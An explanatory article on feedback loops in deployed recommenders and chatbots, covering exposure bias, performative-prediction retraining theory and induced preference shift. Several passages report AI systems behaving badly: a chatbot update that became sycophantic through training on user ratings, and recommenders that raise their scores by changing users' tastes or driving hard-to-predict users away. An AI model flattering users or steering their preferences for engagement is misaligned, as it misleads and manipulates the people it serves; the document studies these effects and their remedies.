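# Feedback effects in deployed recommender and dialogue systems

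## How a deployed system comes to learn from its own effects

Recommender systems choose which videos, products, posts or songs a person sees from catalogues too large to browse. Chatbots built on large language models write answers to whatever a person types. Companies that run either kind of system commonly record how people respond to it and use those records to train the next version, a step called retraining. Because people were responding to the system's earlier outputs, part of what the new version learns results from what the old version did. In this cycle, called a feedback loop, the system's outputs affect people, and their recorded responses change its later outputs.

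A user signal is anything a user does that the company records as a sign of approval or disapproval, such as a click, watch time, a thumbs-up or a follow-up message. Exposure is the set of items or answers a user saw. It limits the signals because a user can't click on a video that never appeared.

### The recommender's cycle

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, divide the cycle into three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the model's recommendations to users. Large services usually split the serving stage in two. A retrieval model narrows the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates, then a ranking model scores them and displays the highest-scoring few.

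Suppose someone uploads a cooking video to a short-video app. The retrieval model represents each video as an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where similar videos lie close together. The model also computes one or more points in that space from a user's viewing history and fetches the videos nearest to them. The method TikTok teams describe in the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) generates 20 such points per request by default. If the cooking video is fetched, it goes to the ranking model, which estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways. *UniFormer* (2026), which concerns a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, names four reactions that its model predicts: an effective view, a long view, a like and a follow.

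Say the video reaches two users. One watches for nine seconds and the other swipes it away after three. *RECAP* (2026) describes how one production system labels such behaviour. The system counts playing a video for more than 7 seconds, or to its end, as an effective view, and counts a video that appeared in the feed without an effective view as a negative. The log therefore gains one positive and one negative example. At the next update, the model raises its estimates for users who resemble the first, so the system shows the video to more of them and logs their responses too.

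Popular items gain when a recommender learns from its own effects. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues explain in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (2024) that each successful recommendation of a popular product adds to its purchase count, and the model later trains on that count. They also point out that some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised than others, so a log dominated by popular products doesn't prove that there is a feedback loop.

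The cycle can be very fast. *Monolith* (2022), a paper on a production recommender, argues for updating the deployed model as often as possible. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, continually trains the live-stream advertising system described in *TAGR* (2026) on incoming logs and periodically copies the new parameters to its servers. To imitate such conditions offline, the TikTok teams split their data into 47 consecutive portions of 2.6 million training examples each, and started training on each portion from the model trained on the previous one.

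### What the log leaves out

The cooking video scored just below the cut-off for a third user, so the system never showed it. The log has no response from that user, who might have loved it. Chen and colleagues define exposure bias by this ambiguity, in which a missing interaction may mean either that the item did not suit the user or that the user never knew of it. In their notation, E is 1 if the item reached the user and S is 1 if the data contain an interaction, so P(S = 0 | E = 0) = 1 whatever the user's taste.

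When training a model, engineers want to minimise its average error over every pairing of a user with an item, but they can compute that average only over the pairings in the log. If those pairings are not a representative sample, the model that fits the log best is generally not the best model, and collecting a larger log in the same way does not fix this.

*PROMISE* (2026) reports that Kuaishou's logs cover over 400 million daily users, about 50 billion interactions a day and more than 100 million items. That is roughly 125 interactions per user per day. Even if each involved a different item, one day's log would hold the average user's response to about one item in 800,000.

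Some training methods go further and treat items a user never saw as signs that the user isn't interested in them. The *X-Rec Technical Report* describes the common approach to retrieval, in which training moves a user's point towards an item the user engaged with and away from a sample of other items. That sample is often drawn at random and can include items the user never saw.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes the result as a closed loop in which users and recommender reinforce each other's choices. The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing items whose appeal is uncertain. *PIE* (2023) introduced a form of exploration on Facebook Watch, out of concern that the training labels would come mainly from items the system itself had recommended. In *Online Matching* (2023), a system for finding good new videos among up to about a million recent uploads,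 the chosen video skips the ranking model and appears at a fixed position on the screen. Because people tend to interact with whatever is at the top of a list, the fixed position keeps the ranker's ordering from affecting the measurement. However, showing less certain content often lowers engagement in the short term.

### The chatbot's cycle

A chatbot starts as a language model pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then fine-tunes the model on example answers written by people or existing models, and afterward applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Developers often get these ratings from a reward model, a separate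 model trained to predict how highly people will rate a response. When choosing its signals, OpenAI considers, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal shapes the resulting chatbot.

Before a full release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. User signals can thus affect both the reward that trains a model and the decision whether to release it.

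A user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and open a café. The chatbot replies with warm encouragement, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. If the company trains on many such ratings, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, training strengthens whatever the approved answers have in common. Some of that will be clarity or accuracy, but some may be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

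The user never saw a blunter answer that asked about savings and rent, so there is no record of how they would have taken it or whether they would have been grateful a year later. A side-by-side comparison shows the user only one alternative. The model could have written a practically unlimited number of answers, so users leave more of the possible outputs unseen than they do with a recommender. A reward model can score answers that no user has read, but only by extrapolating from answers that earlier versions wrote.

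Chatbot developers have more choice than recommender engineers about whether to train on their users' feedback, since they can pay trained annotators to rate answers instead. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that, compared with annotators' ratings, ordinary users' feedback is cheap and plentiful, comes with its context, and may be more representative. The paper also finds that a lack of standards and guidance holds companies back from using this feedback for fine-tuning. Update schedules can also differ. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, while Kuaishou's advertising model trains continually.

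### Five routes by which behaviour changes after release

A deployed system learns from its own effects most directly when it is trained on user signals. Clicks and thumbs-ups become labels or rewards, and the next version produces more of whatever received them.

Training on data that the system selected or wrote can change its behaviour even when the training doesn't use people's approval. A recommender's log contains only the items it showed. A chatbot's text can end up in the training data for a later model, and OpenAI's fine-tuning examples include answers by existing models. Systems are often trained both on such data and on people's approval, but the resulting problems need different remedies, because better ratings would not restore the items missing from a log and showing a wider selection of items would not correct ratings that reward flattery.

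Someone who sees many videos of one kind may come to want more of them, which is a preference shift if the recommendations caused it. Even if the model then predicts this person's clicks very well, an engineer cannot tell from the clicks alone whether the taste existed before the recommendations or whether they helped create it.

The set of users, or what they use the system for, may change even when each individual stays the same. People whom a system serves badly leave and stop supplying it with data. OpenAI reported in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Such a shift changes the mix of prompts and ratings from which a chatbot learns. OpenAI's account does not establish how much of the shift was caused by ChatGPT's own behaviour.

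Finally, a system can adapt without retraining, within a conversation or through stored memory, because its input grows while its parameters stay fixed. A chatbot's next answer depends on the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers and the user's reactions to them, and a memory feature carries such material into later conversations. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase. Recommenders can adapt in a similar way. *RECAP* builds a written profile of each user from up to 500 recent effective views and revises it in batches of up to 50, so what a person watched changes the profile the system uses.

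Behaviour also changes for reasons that involve none of these routes. A pandemic or a financial crisis alters what people click on and ask about, whatever the system shows them. Companies also redesign their systems on purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms frequently adjust the weights in their ranking formulas. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that in January 2026 the social network X published feed code that ranks posts by predicted engagement instead of hand-engineered features. From outside, a change of weights can look like a feedback loop, because both can change the feed. Telling them apart requires a record of what the company changed and when, and even that may not be enough, because companies often make such changes in response to user signals.

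### Loops classified by the component they pass through

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a system's decision changes. In this process, a person encounters the system, the system measures some of the person's features, a model predicts an outcome, and a decision follows. The decision can change five components, and the classification covers the examples in 24 papers that the researchers reviewed.

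| Loop | What the decision alters | Example from Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes into contact with the system | Non-native speakers get poor results from a voice assistant and stop using it, so new data come from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measurements that the model takes as input | Viewing time depends on what the recommender suggested, even if the viewer's interests stay the same |
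| Model | The data for retraining or evaluation | A hiring model receives information only about the candidates the firm hired |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A lender charges a supposedly risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

The five routes map onto this scheme only roughly. Both kinds of training pass through the model component. A change in the users themselves is an individual loop, and a change in which people use the system is a sampling loop. Memory and viewing histories work as feature loops. An outcome loop occurs when the way an item is recommended changes the response to it, as when a user clicks a video because it was at the top. Any of these loops can produce performativity, which means that a deployed model's predictions influence the outcomes it predicts. Under some conditions, repeated retraining then settles at a stable point,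 a model that further retraining doesn't change.

Pagan and colleagues also simulated each loop in a toy recommender with one item and 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling case, people who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. Feedback is not inherently harmful, however. In the feature case, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accumulating evidence had nearly removed the error after 50,000 steps. In the outcome case, the model learned to predict clicks, but its predictions moved about 0.2 away from users' real interest. Such results depend largely on the rules for how users behave. In the individual case, the simulation assumed that every recommendation strengthens interest and every omission weakens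 it, and opinions polarised as a result.

Causes are easier to isolate in simulations than in live services, but simulations are less realistic, so the two kinds of evidence need to be read separately. A simulation's designers set each user's true interests and can switch on one feedback loop at a time. A live service has real users, but nobody observes their interests directly, and changes tend to be released together. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and the company's early assessment was only that each may have contributed to the sycophancy. Research has so far leaned towards settings that are easier to control. Among the 123 papers on popularity bias that Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed, user studies and field tests were very rare.

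## Theory of repeated retraining: when it converges and when it diverges

When a company keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced, the model may settle, swing back and forth between versions, or move ever further from where it started. The outcome depends largely on how strongly people react to the model. Most of the theory assumes that the company has unlimited data and finds the exact best-fitting model in every round, which ignores many practical difficulties but isolates the effect of feedback.

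### Stable models and optimal models

The standard framework comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2020. In it, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D, links each model to the data that follows from its deployment, so D(θ) is the distribution of data people generate once θ is in service. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every model, but for a recommender it varies because exposure and ranking affect what people watch.

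A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the outcome, and Risk(θ, D) is a model's average loss on data from D. The framework then defines two goals:

- A performatively stable model, θS, has the lowest risk on the data that it produces itself. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θS)), where the data stay fixed while θ varies. Retraining on those data returns θS again, so this is what the previous section called a stable point.
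- A performatively optimal model, θO, has the lowest risk after deployment. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change along with the model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to videos. Suppose that users would finish 70% of music videos and 30% of news videos if predictions had no influence, and that each percentage point by which a prediction lies above or below 50% moves the actual completion rate 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% for music and 25% for news, which match the actual completion rates. The optimal model predicts 83.3% and 16.7%, while users actually finish 76.7% and 23.3%. Its predictions are exaggerated, but its average squared error is 0.1833, against 0.1875 for the stable model, because the exaggeration makes users' behaviour more lopsided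 and therefore easier to predict.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general. A company can check stability using only the data from its deployed model, but to check optimality it would need to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a company collects there never contradict the model, even if a much better one exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite earlier research showing that, in the worst case, a stable solution has the highest possible risk after deployment. Even an optimal model may or may not be good for viewers, because low risk means only that the company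 forecasts viewing accurately.

There are therefore two ways to reduce risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning fits the model to people as they currently behave, and steering changes their behaviour so that it becomes easier to predict. Suppose the company in the video example replaces its stable model with the optimal one. On the data it has already collected, the new model's error is 0.1944, which is worse than the old model's 0.1875. Once deployed, the new model shifts users' behaviour and its error drops to 0.1833, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

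Ordinary retraining would reject the optimal model because it compares candidates only on existing data. But retraining can still steer people unintentionally. The stable model in the example raised the completion rate for music from 70% to 75%, though the distribution map does not show whether users' tastes also changed.

### The 2020 theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if people's reaction to the model is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss.

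Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance ‖θ − φ‖ apart, the distributions D(θ) and D(φ) differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. In the theorem, this difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Smoothness, L, limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient of the loss, the slope that training follows downhill. Strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upward. Retraining converges if εL < γ, and each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 0.9, a tenfold reduction can take 22 rounds.

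To prove this, take two models, θ and φ, and let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models the company gets by retraining on their respective data.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the two distributions differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. G(φ) is the best model for φ's data, so the average gradient at G(φ) on those data is zero. On θ's data, the gradient at the same point can be at most Lε‖θ − φ‖.
3. The best model for θ's data is G(θ). Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the gradient at G(φ) on θ's data must be at least γ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖.
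4. Together these give ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εL/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εL/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, which means it brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then leaves exactly one model unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to that model from any starting point.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. One of their counterexamples behaves like a navigation app that predicts congestion on a road, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction is 0.5 or more, drivers avoid the road and congestion is 0. If it is lower, they take the road and congestion is 1. When the company retrains the model on the latest data, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. In another counterexample the loss is linear, and the model jumps between −1 and 1 however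 weak its influence is.

A related result shows that every stable model lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When people react weakly to the model, a stable model is thus close to the best available. Both results are least informative for the systems where feedback is strongest. The theorem also does not directly cover the neural networks behind large recommenders and chatbots, because their losses are generally not strongly convex.

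### Strong influence and the stable signal

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies what happens when the model's influence is large. He assumes that after a company deploys predictions f(t), the average outcome for each item is α f* + β f(t). Here f* is a stable signal that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality, α > 0 is the strength of that signal, and β is the model's influence. In his example, the outcome is watch time, and β is positive because the platform displays videos more prominently when their predicted watch time is high.

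At each round, the company chooses for every item the prediction a that minimises the average of (a − y)² + δa², where y is the observed outcome. The term δa² is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, and δ sets its strength. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives (1 + δ)a = average outcome. Substituting Hardt's formula for the average outcome gives the update:

f(t+1) = (α f* + β f(t)) / (1 + δ)

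Retraining leaves the predictions unchanged when they equal α f* / (1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the difference from that value by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting point if and only if |β| < 1 + δ. For a single item, this is the 2020 condition with ε = |β|, L = 2 and γ = 2(1 + δ). Perdomo and colleagues had already suggested adding regularisation to make retraining converge.

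Hardt adds that the final predictions after repeated retraining are a positive multiple of f*, so they rank items by the stable signal even if β is many times larger than α. In Hardt's analysis, regularisation controls feedback, whereas engineers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. For any positive β, setting δ = 2β guarantees convergence.

Take two items of quality 1.0 and 0.9, and let α = 0.2. The first predictions, at round 0, are badly wrong: 0.4 for the better item and 1.6 for the worse one. With β = 0.9 and no regularisation, the first retraining gives the better item 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.56 and the worse item 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.62. Continuing in this way, and repeating the exercise with other values of β and δ, gives these results:

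| β | δ | Predictions at round 10 (better item, worse item) | Long-run predictions | Better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.44, 1.73 | 2.00, 1.80 | From round 19 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 4.22, 7.02 | Grow without limit | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.496, 0.502 | 0.50, 0.45 | From round 11 |

When β = 1.1 and there is no regularisation, the worse item's lead after t rounds is 0.2 + 1.1^t, which keeps growing. If the better item had started less than 0.2 behind, it would have pulled ahead, so the first predictions determine which item ends up ahead. There is a stable point at −2.0 and −1.8, but it predicts negative watch times and ranks the items in the wrong order, and retraining moves the predictions away from it.

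Regularisation corrects the ranking but makes the predictions less accurate. With δ = 0.5, the model ends up predicting 0.50 for the better item, whose actual outcome is 0.2 + 1.1 × 0.50 = 0.75. A system that only ranks items can tolerate this error, but one that uses the predicted values, for example to price advertisements, would need to correct them.

In principle, the company could learn the correct order of the two items at round 2 instead of round 11. In the regularised run, the worse item's prediction falls by 0.307 in the first round and by 0.225 in the second. The ratio of the second change to the first is β/(1 + δ), or 0.733, so an engineer who knows that δ = 0.5 can infer that β = 1.1. Subtracting the model's influence then leaves α f*, which is 0.20 for the better item and 0.18 for the worse one. But this calculation assumes that β and f* stay constant, and Hardt shows that the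 ratio no longer gives β if they drift.

A system that only needs a ranking can also control feedback by normalisation, rescaling the whole set of predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proves that the deployed predictions then approach the direction of f* for any positive β, unless they start out exactly opposite to it. The remaining error, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and f*, is multiplied by at most β/(α + β) each round. In his example, a click is 90% due to display ranking and 10% due to quality, and he concludes that repeated training eventually settles on quality. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the factor is 0.9, which guarantees a tenfold reduction in error within 22 rounds, though many videos may have lost their audience by then.

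### Where the assumptions fail

Hardt's result still holds if a deployed model makes some kinds of item much rarer in the data, but not if any kind disappears. A recommender that shows only its highest-ranked items breaks this condition. If the system in the example displayed only the item with the higher prediction, and left the other prediction unchanged for lack of data, the prediction for the better item would stay at 0.4 while that for the worse one rose from 1.6 towards 1.8 in the run with β = 0.9. The error would be permanent, and regularisation would not reliably remove it. The exploration methods in the previous section supply the missing observations. A model can also generalise from items it has shown to similar ones it has not. Hardt's version for linear models requires only that the features of the displayed items vary enough, provided the linear formula is correct.

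Under the theory's assumption of unlimited data, even an item that one user in a million sees gets an exact estimate, but in a real log that estimate would be mostly noise.

The model's influence may also differ between items. A video with a striking thumbnail might gain more from a prominent position than a plainer one. Hardt finds that in this case the stable point need not follow f*. Suppose β is 0.85 for the better item and 0.9 for the worse one. Without regularisation, the predictions settle at 0.2/0.15 = 1.33 and 0.18/0.1 = 1.80, so the worse item ranks first permanently. A δ above 0.35 would restore the right order, but to choose it the company would have to know how much the influence varies.

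There also has to be a stable signal. If a song is popular only because the system promotes it, α is zero, and retraining with a positive β multiplies every prediction by the same factor. The initial ranking then lasts indefinitely, whether the predictions grow or shrink. When a stable signal f* exists, it contains everything that attracts watch time regardless of the model, which could include misleading titles as well as quality. Hardt's argument is mathematical, and he doesn't estimate α or β for a real platform.

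Chatbots fit this account less neatly. The nearest equivalent of f(t) is the score that a reward model gives an answer. This score mainly affects which answers the chatbot writes later, and low-scoring kinds of answer can become so rare that users no longer rate them. If users favour agreeable answers whichever version they use, that preference is part of the stable signal, and retraining would converge on it. Convergence therefore does not rule out sycophancy. Hardt does apply the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from their own output, with human-written text as the stable signal.

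### Users who respond gradually

In the original framework, people react to each model as if it were the first they had encountered. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) drops this assumption and lets the new data distribution depend on both the current model and the previous distribution, so habits can persist from one round to the next.

They show that such memory can make convergence harder. In their example, the next outcome equals 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (current prediction). The retrained model predicts the previous outcome, so the two effects add and each change in the prediction is 2ε times the one before. Retraining converges only if ε is below 0.5, whereas the 2020 condition would have allowed any ε below 1. Their general theorem requires ε(1 + L/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the response to the previous data as well as to the model.

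Memory need not have this effect if old habits dilute the response to the new model instead of adding to it. Brown and colleagues also describe a population in which the data are a weighted mixture of the previous data and the response to the latest model. If the two weights are equal in the two-item example with β = 0.9 and δ = 0, and the starting data match the first predictions, the predictions still converge to 2.00 and 1.80. However, the remaining error shrinks by 5% per round instead of 10%, and the better item takes the lead at round 38 instead of round 19.

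A company whose users adapt slowly could wait for them to adjust before it retrains. Brown and colleagues tested this in a simulation of loan applicants who change their financial details to suit a bank's model, with three groups that learn about new models at different speeds. When the applicants' response was weak or moderate, waiting reduced the number of retrainings needed for convergence, though convergence took more time overall. Accuracy also became high long before the model stopped changing, so a model that is still changing may already predict well.

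Circumstances can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Hardt shows that if |β|/(1 + δ) stays below some fixed number smaller than 1 at every round, the influence of the first predictions still fades. But the model may never settle; if the stable signal follows a seasonal cycle, for instance, the predictions eventually cycle too.

These conditions are hard to check in a live service. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that people respond according to a fixed rule, let alone to measure how sensitive that response is. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional, meaning that simple retraining is a sensible policy if people's response is not too sensitive.

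### Stability without assumptions about people

Farina and Perdomo avoid assumptions about people's responses by requiring a mixture of models, rather than a single model, to be stable. In their setup, a company picks at random among the models it has trained so far. This mixture is stable if no single replacement model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

Farina and Perdomo's result applies to no-regret algorithms. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by the number of rounds, T, approaches zero as T grows. They prove that a uniform random choice among the T models from such an algorithm is stable, on average, to within regret/T. They assume that the loss is bounded, but assume nothing about how people respond. The proof works because no-regret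 guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and people who react to a model are never worse than such an opponent.

Low-regret methods for convex losses include common ones such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each new observation. The result also applies to retraining on all past data if the loss is strongly convex. In the navigation example, a model that learns only from the latest round flips between 0 and 1 forever, but one that learns from the whole history approaches 0.5, which is also the optimal prediction.

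Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite other researchers' proof that when people respond strongly, finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method. They extend their own guarantee to users with memory. In that case, the average loss of the deployed models is almost as low as the best fixed model's would have been on the same data.

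This kind of stability is much weaker than what Hardt proves. The individual models in a mixture can keep changing, and a company that deploys only its latest model does not get the guarantee. The best fixed model is also a benchmark only on data that the deployed models have already shaped, so the result does not show that a different history would have been worse for the company or its users. Stability in this sense also does not imply a useful ranking. In the two-item example, where β = 1.1 and δ = 0, if a company prevents the runaway by capping predictions at 10, the predictions for both items reach the cap by round 17 and stay there. The model is then stable, but its predictions no longer show which item is better.

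## Theory of changing users: shifted preferences and shifted audiences

A distribution map shows how users' behaviour changes with the model, but not why. If users finish more music videos after an update, they may have come to like music more, or people who preferred news may have left. Other theoretical work models preference shift and population shift directly.

### Interests that grow with exposure

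Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item, or in a category such as cooking videos, by a number μ. They call the interest degenerate if repeated exposure eventually carries it further from its starting value than any limit one could name. In the simplest version, each exposure changes interest by a fixed rule:

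μ(t+1) = (1 + k) μ(t) + b

Here k measures how strongly current interest affects the next change, and b is a constant drift. Unless k is zero, interest has a resting level at −b/k, and each exposure multiplies the distance from that level by 1 + k. Interest settles at that level if k is between −2 and 0. If k is positive, the distance grows exponentially, and if k is below −2, interest swings above and below the resting level by growing amounts. Suppose someone's interest starts 0.1 above the resting level. After a hundred exposures, the distance grows to about 13 if k = 0.05 and shrinks to 0.0006 if k = −0.05.

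Regularisation controlled runaway predictions in Hardt's model, but it cannot change k, which describes the user. The company controls only how often an item appears.

Jiang and colleagues also allow random changes. They prove that interest will eventually exceed any bound if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. This condition is so mild that even an interest that tends to return to normal will make a rare large excursion if exposure continues forever. To prove that interest moves outwards without limit and never comes back, they also assume that single steps are bounded and that extreme interests drift further outwards on average.

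The paper's simulation has 100 items, and the system shows five at a time. The user is more likely to click on items that interest them more. Each item has its own step, between −0.01 and 0.01, which is added to the user's interest in the item after a click and subtracted if the user ignores it. The paper states that interest in every item then diverges, but its theorem supports this only for items with positive steps. If the step is negative, clicks reduce interest, so a strong interest tends to fall back.

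Interests degenerated faster when the system had better information about the user. Over 5,000 rounds, they degenerated fastest under a system that was given every item's step and always showed the items with the largest steps, and next fastest under one that was given the user's exact current interests. Degeneration was slower under two standard exploration methods, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, and slowest under random recommendations. Under every system except the random one, both the recommendations and the strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

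Exploration slows degeneration by spreading exposure over more items, but a little exploration can speed it up. When Jiang and colleagues added slight noise to the system with access to users' current interests, degeneration sped up because the noise uncovered items whose appeal grew faster than that of the initial favourites. More noise slowed it again.

A growing pool of items can stop degeneration if the system limits how often it shows each one. With five items per round and a cap of 20 showings per item, the system needs at least one new item every four rounds, so the pool must grow linearly with time. Growth alone is not enough. When five new items arrived each round, degeneration stopped under random recommendation and both exploration methods, but it continued under the two systems with perfect knowledge, which kept recommending the same items. The model also treats items as independent.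 If a hundred new cooking videos all reinforce the same interest in cooking, a cap on each video does little to limit exposure to the subject.

### Raising a score by changing the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a recommender to raise its score by making its users easier to predict. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. This includes changes in what existing users click on and the departure of users who are hard to predict. When developers train a system on human feedback, ratings can likewise rise because the system has changed the raters' preferences. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and prevents the predicted crash.

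Many recommenders train only on the next response. Such training should not favour changing someone's taste, because the benefit comes from later clicks, which do not count towards the current update. Krueger and colleagues accept that a truly short-sighted learner has no incentive to cause such shifts, but they show that short-sightedness is hard to achieve. In their terms, an incentive is present whenever a behaviour would raise the score, but it stays hidden if the training procedure would not learn that behaviour. An outer process that compares several learners after they have run for a while can reveal the incentive, because later results affect that comparison.

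They demonstrated this with a small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5, but a learner that counts only the current reward should defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way did. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and frequent replacement, cooperation often took hold, although each learner's training still counted only the immediate reward.

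It could happen even when the outer process judged only a single round. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it is already benefiting from that. The same correlation caused Q-learning, a learning method, to mostly cooperate in 10 of 30 runs without any outer selection, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Twenty learners each served a separate copy of the population, and every ten steps the outer process selected among them on accuracy alone. Accuracy rose faster with this selection than without it. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed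 more overall. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

The rules guarantee some shift, so the informative result is the increase that selection caused. At equal accuracy, selection increased the shift when accuracy was above 60% and reduced it when accuracy was lower. The overall pattern also appeared only when the audience changed faster than individual interests.

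Context swapping, a proposed remedy, rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from changes it made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the small tests but did not help in the news simulation, where the copies diverged and came to need different recommendations.

### A/B tests as a selection process

The argument plausibly extends to A/B tests, since a company usually keeps whichever version scores better. Suppose users click on 10% of version A's recommendations every day. Version B starts at 9.8%, but it shifts its users' tastes towards items that are easy to supply, and its click rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. In a three-day test, A scores higher, with an average of 10% to B's 9.9%. In a two-week test, B scores higher, with an average of 10.45%. The company would then deploy B even if both versions had been trained only on the next click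 and no engineer had meant to change anyone's taste.

Selection by A/B test is probably much weaker than in the simulation, which chose among 20 learners every ten steps. A company may test only a few versions, with long gaps between tests. Preference shifts affect which version wins only if some versions shift preferences more than others, and by enough to stand out from noise. The effect accumulates only if later versions also inherit whatever caused the shifts, for example by starting from the winner's parameters.

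A longer test reveals harms that take time to appear, but if people stay with one version throughout, it also credits that version with clicks that come from tastes the version created. Moving people between versions would share this benefit among them, much like context swapping, but the news simulation gives little reason to rely on that approach. The choice of measure can strengthen the effect. A chatbot test that rewards frequent return visits could favour a version that makes people more dependent on it, even if no single answer earns a higher rating.

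Giving both groups the same version after an A/B test is one way to check for a preference shift. If B's former users still choose differently from A's, the test probably changed the users' preferences as well as what they saw.

### Penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is deployed. A neural network is trained on logs of the items a system showed and the ones users chose. It learns to infer a user's next preferences from that history, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To assess a new recommender, the method simulates the next set of items the recommender would show, draws a choice for the user, adds both to the history and repeats. The logs need to come from varied recommenders because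 the network must predict reactions to histories that are not in its training data.

The method then needs a baseline set of preferences to measure the shift against. It takes the items a user chose under the new recommender and compares their value under the user's new preferences with their value under the baseline. If someone now values political commentary at 5 but would have valued it at 1 under the baseline, each piece of commentary they choose adds 4 to the measured shift.

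Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The simpler one is the user's initial preferences, but people change their minds for good reasons, and a system optimised only for this baseline would try to keep them as they were. The other is meant to reflect how preferences would change naturally. Ideally, it would describe a user who could consider all available content without a recommender filtering it. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so the researchers instead use the preferences a user would develop with a random recommender.

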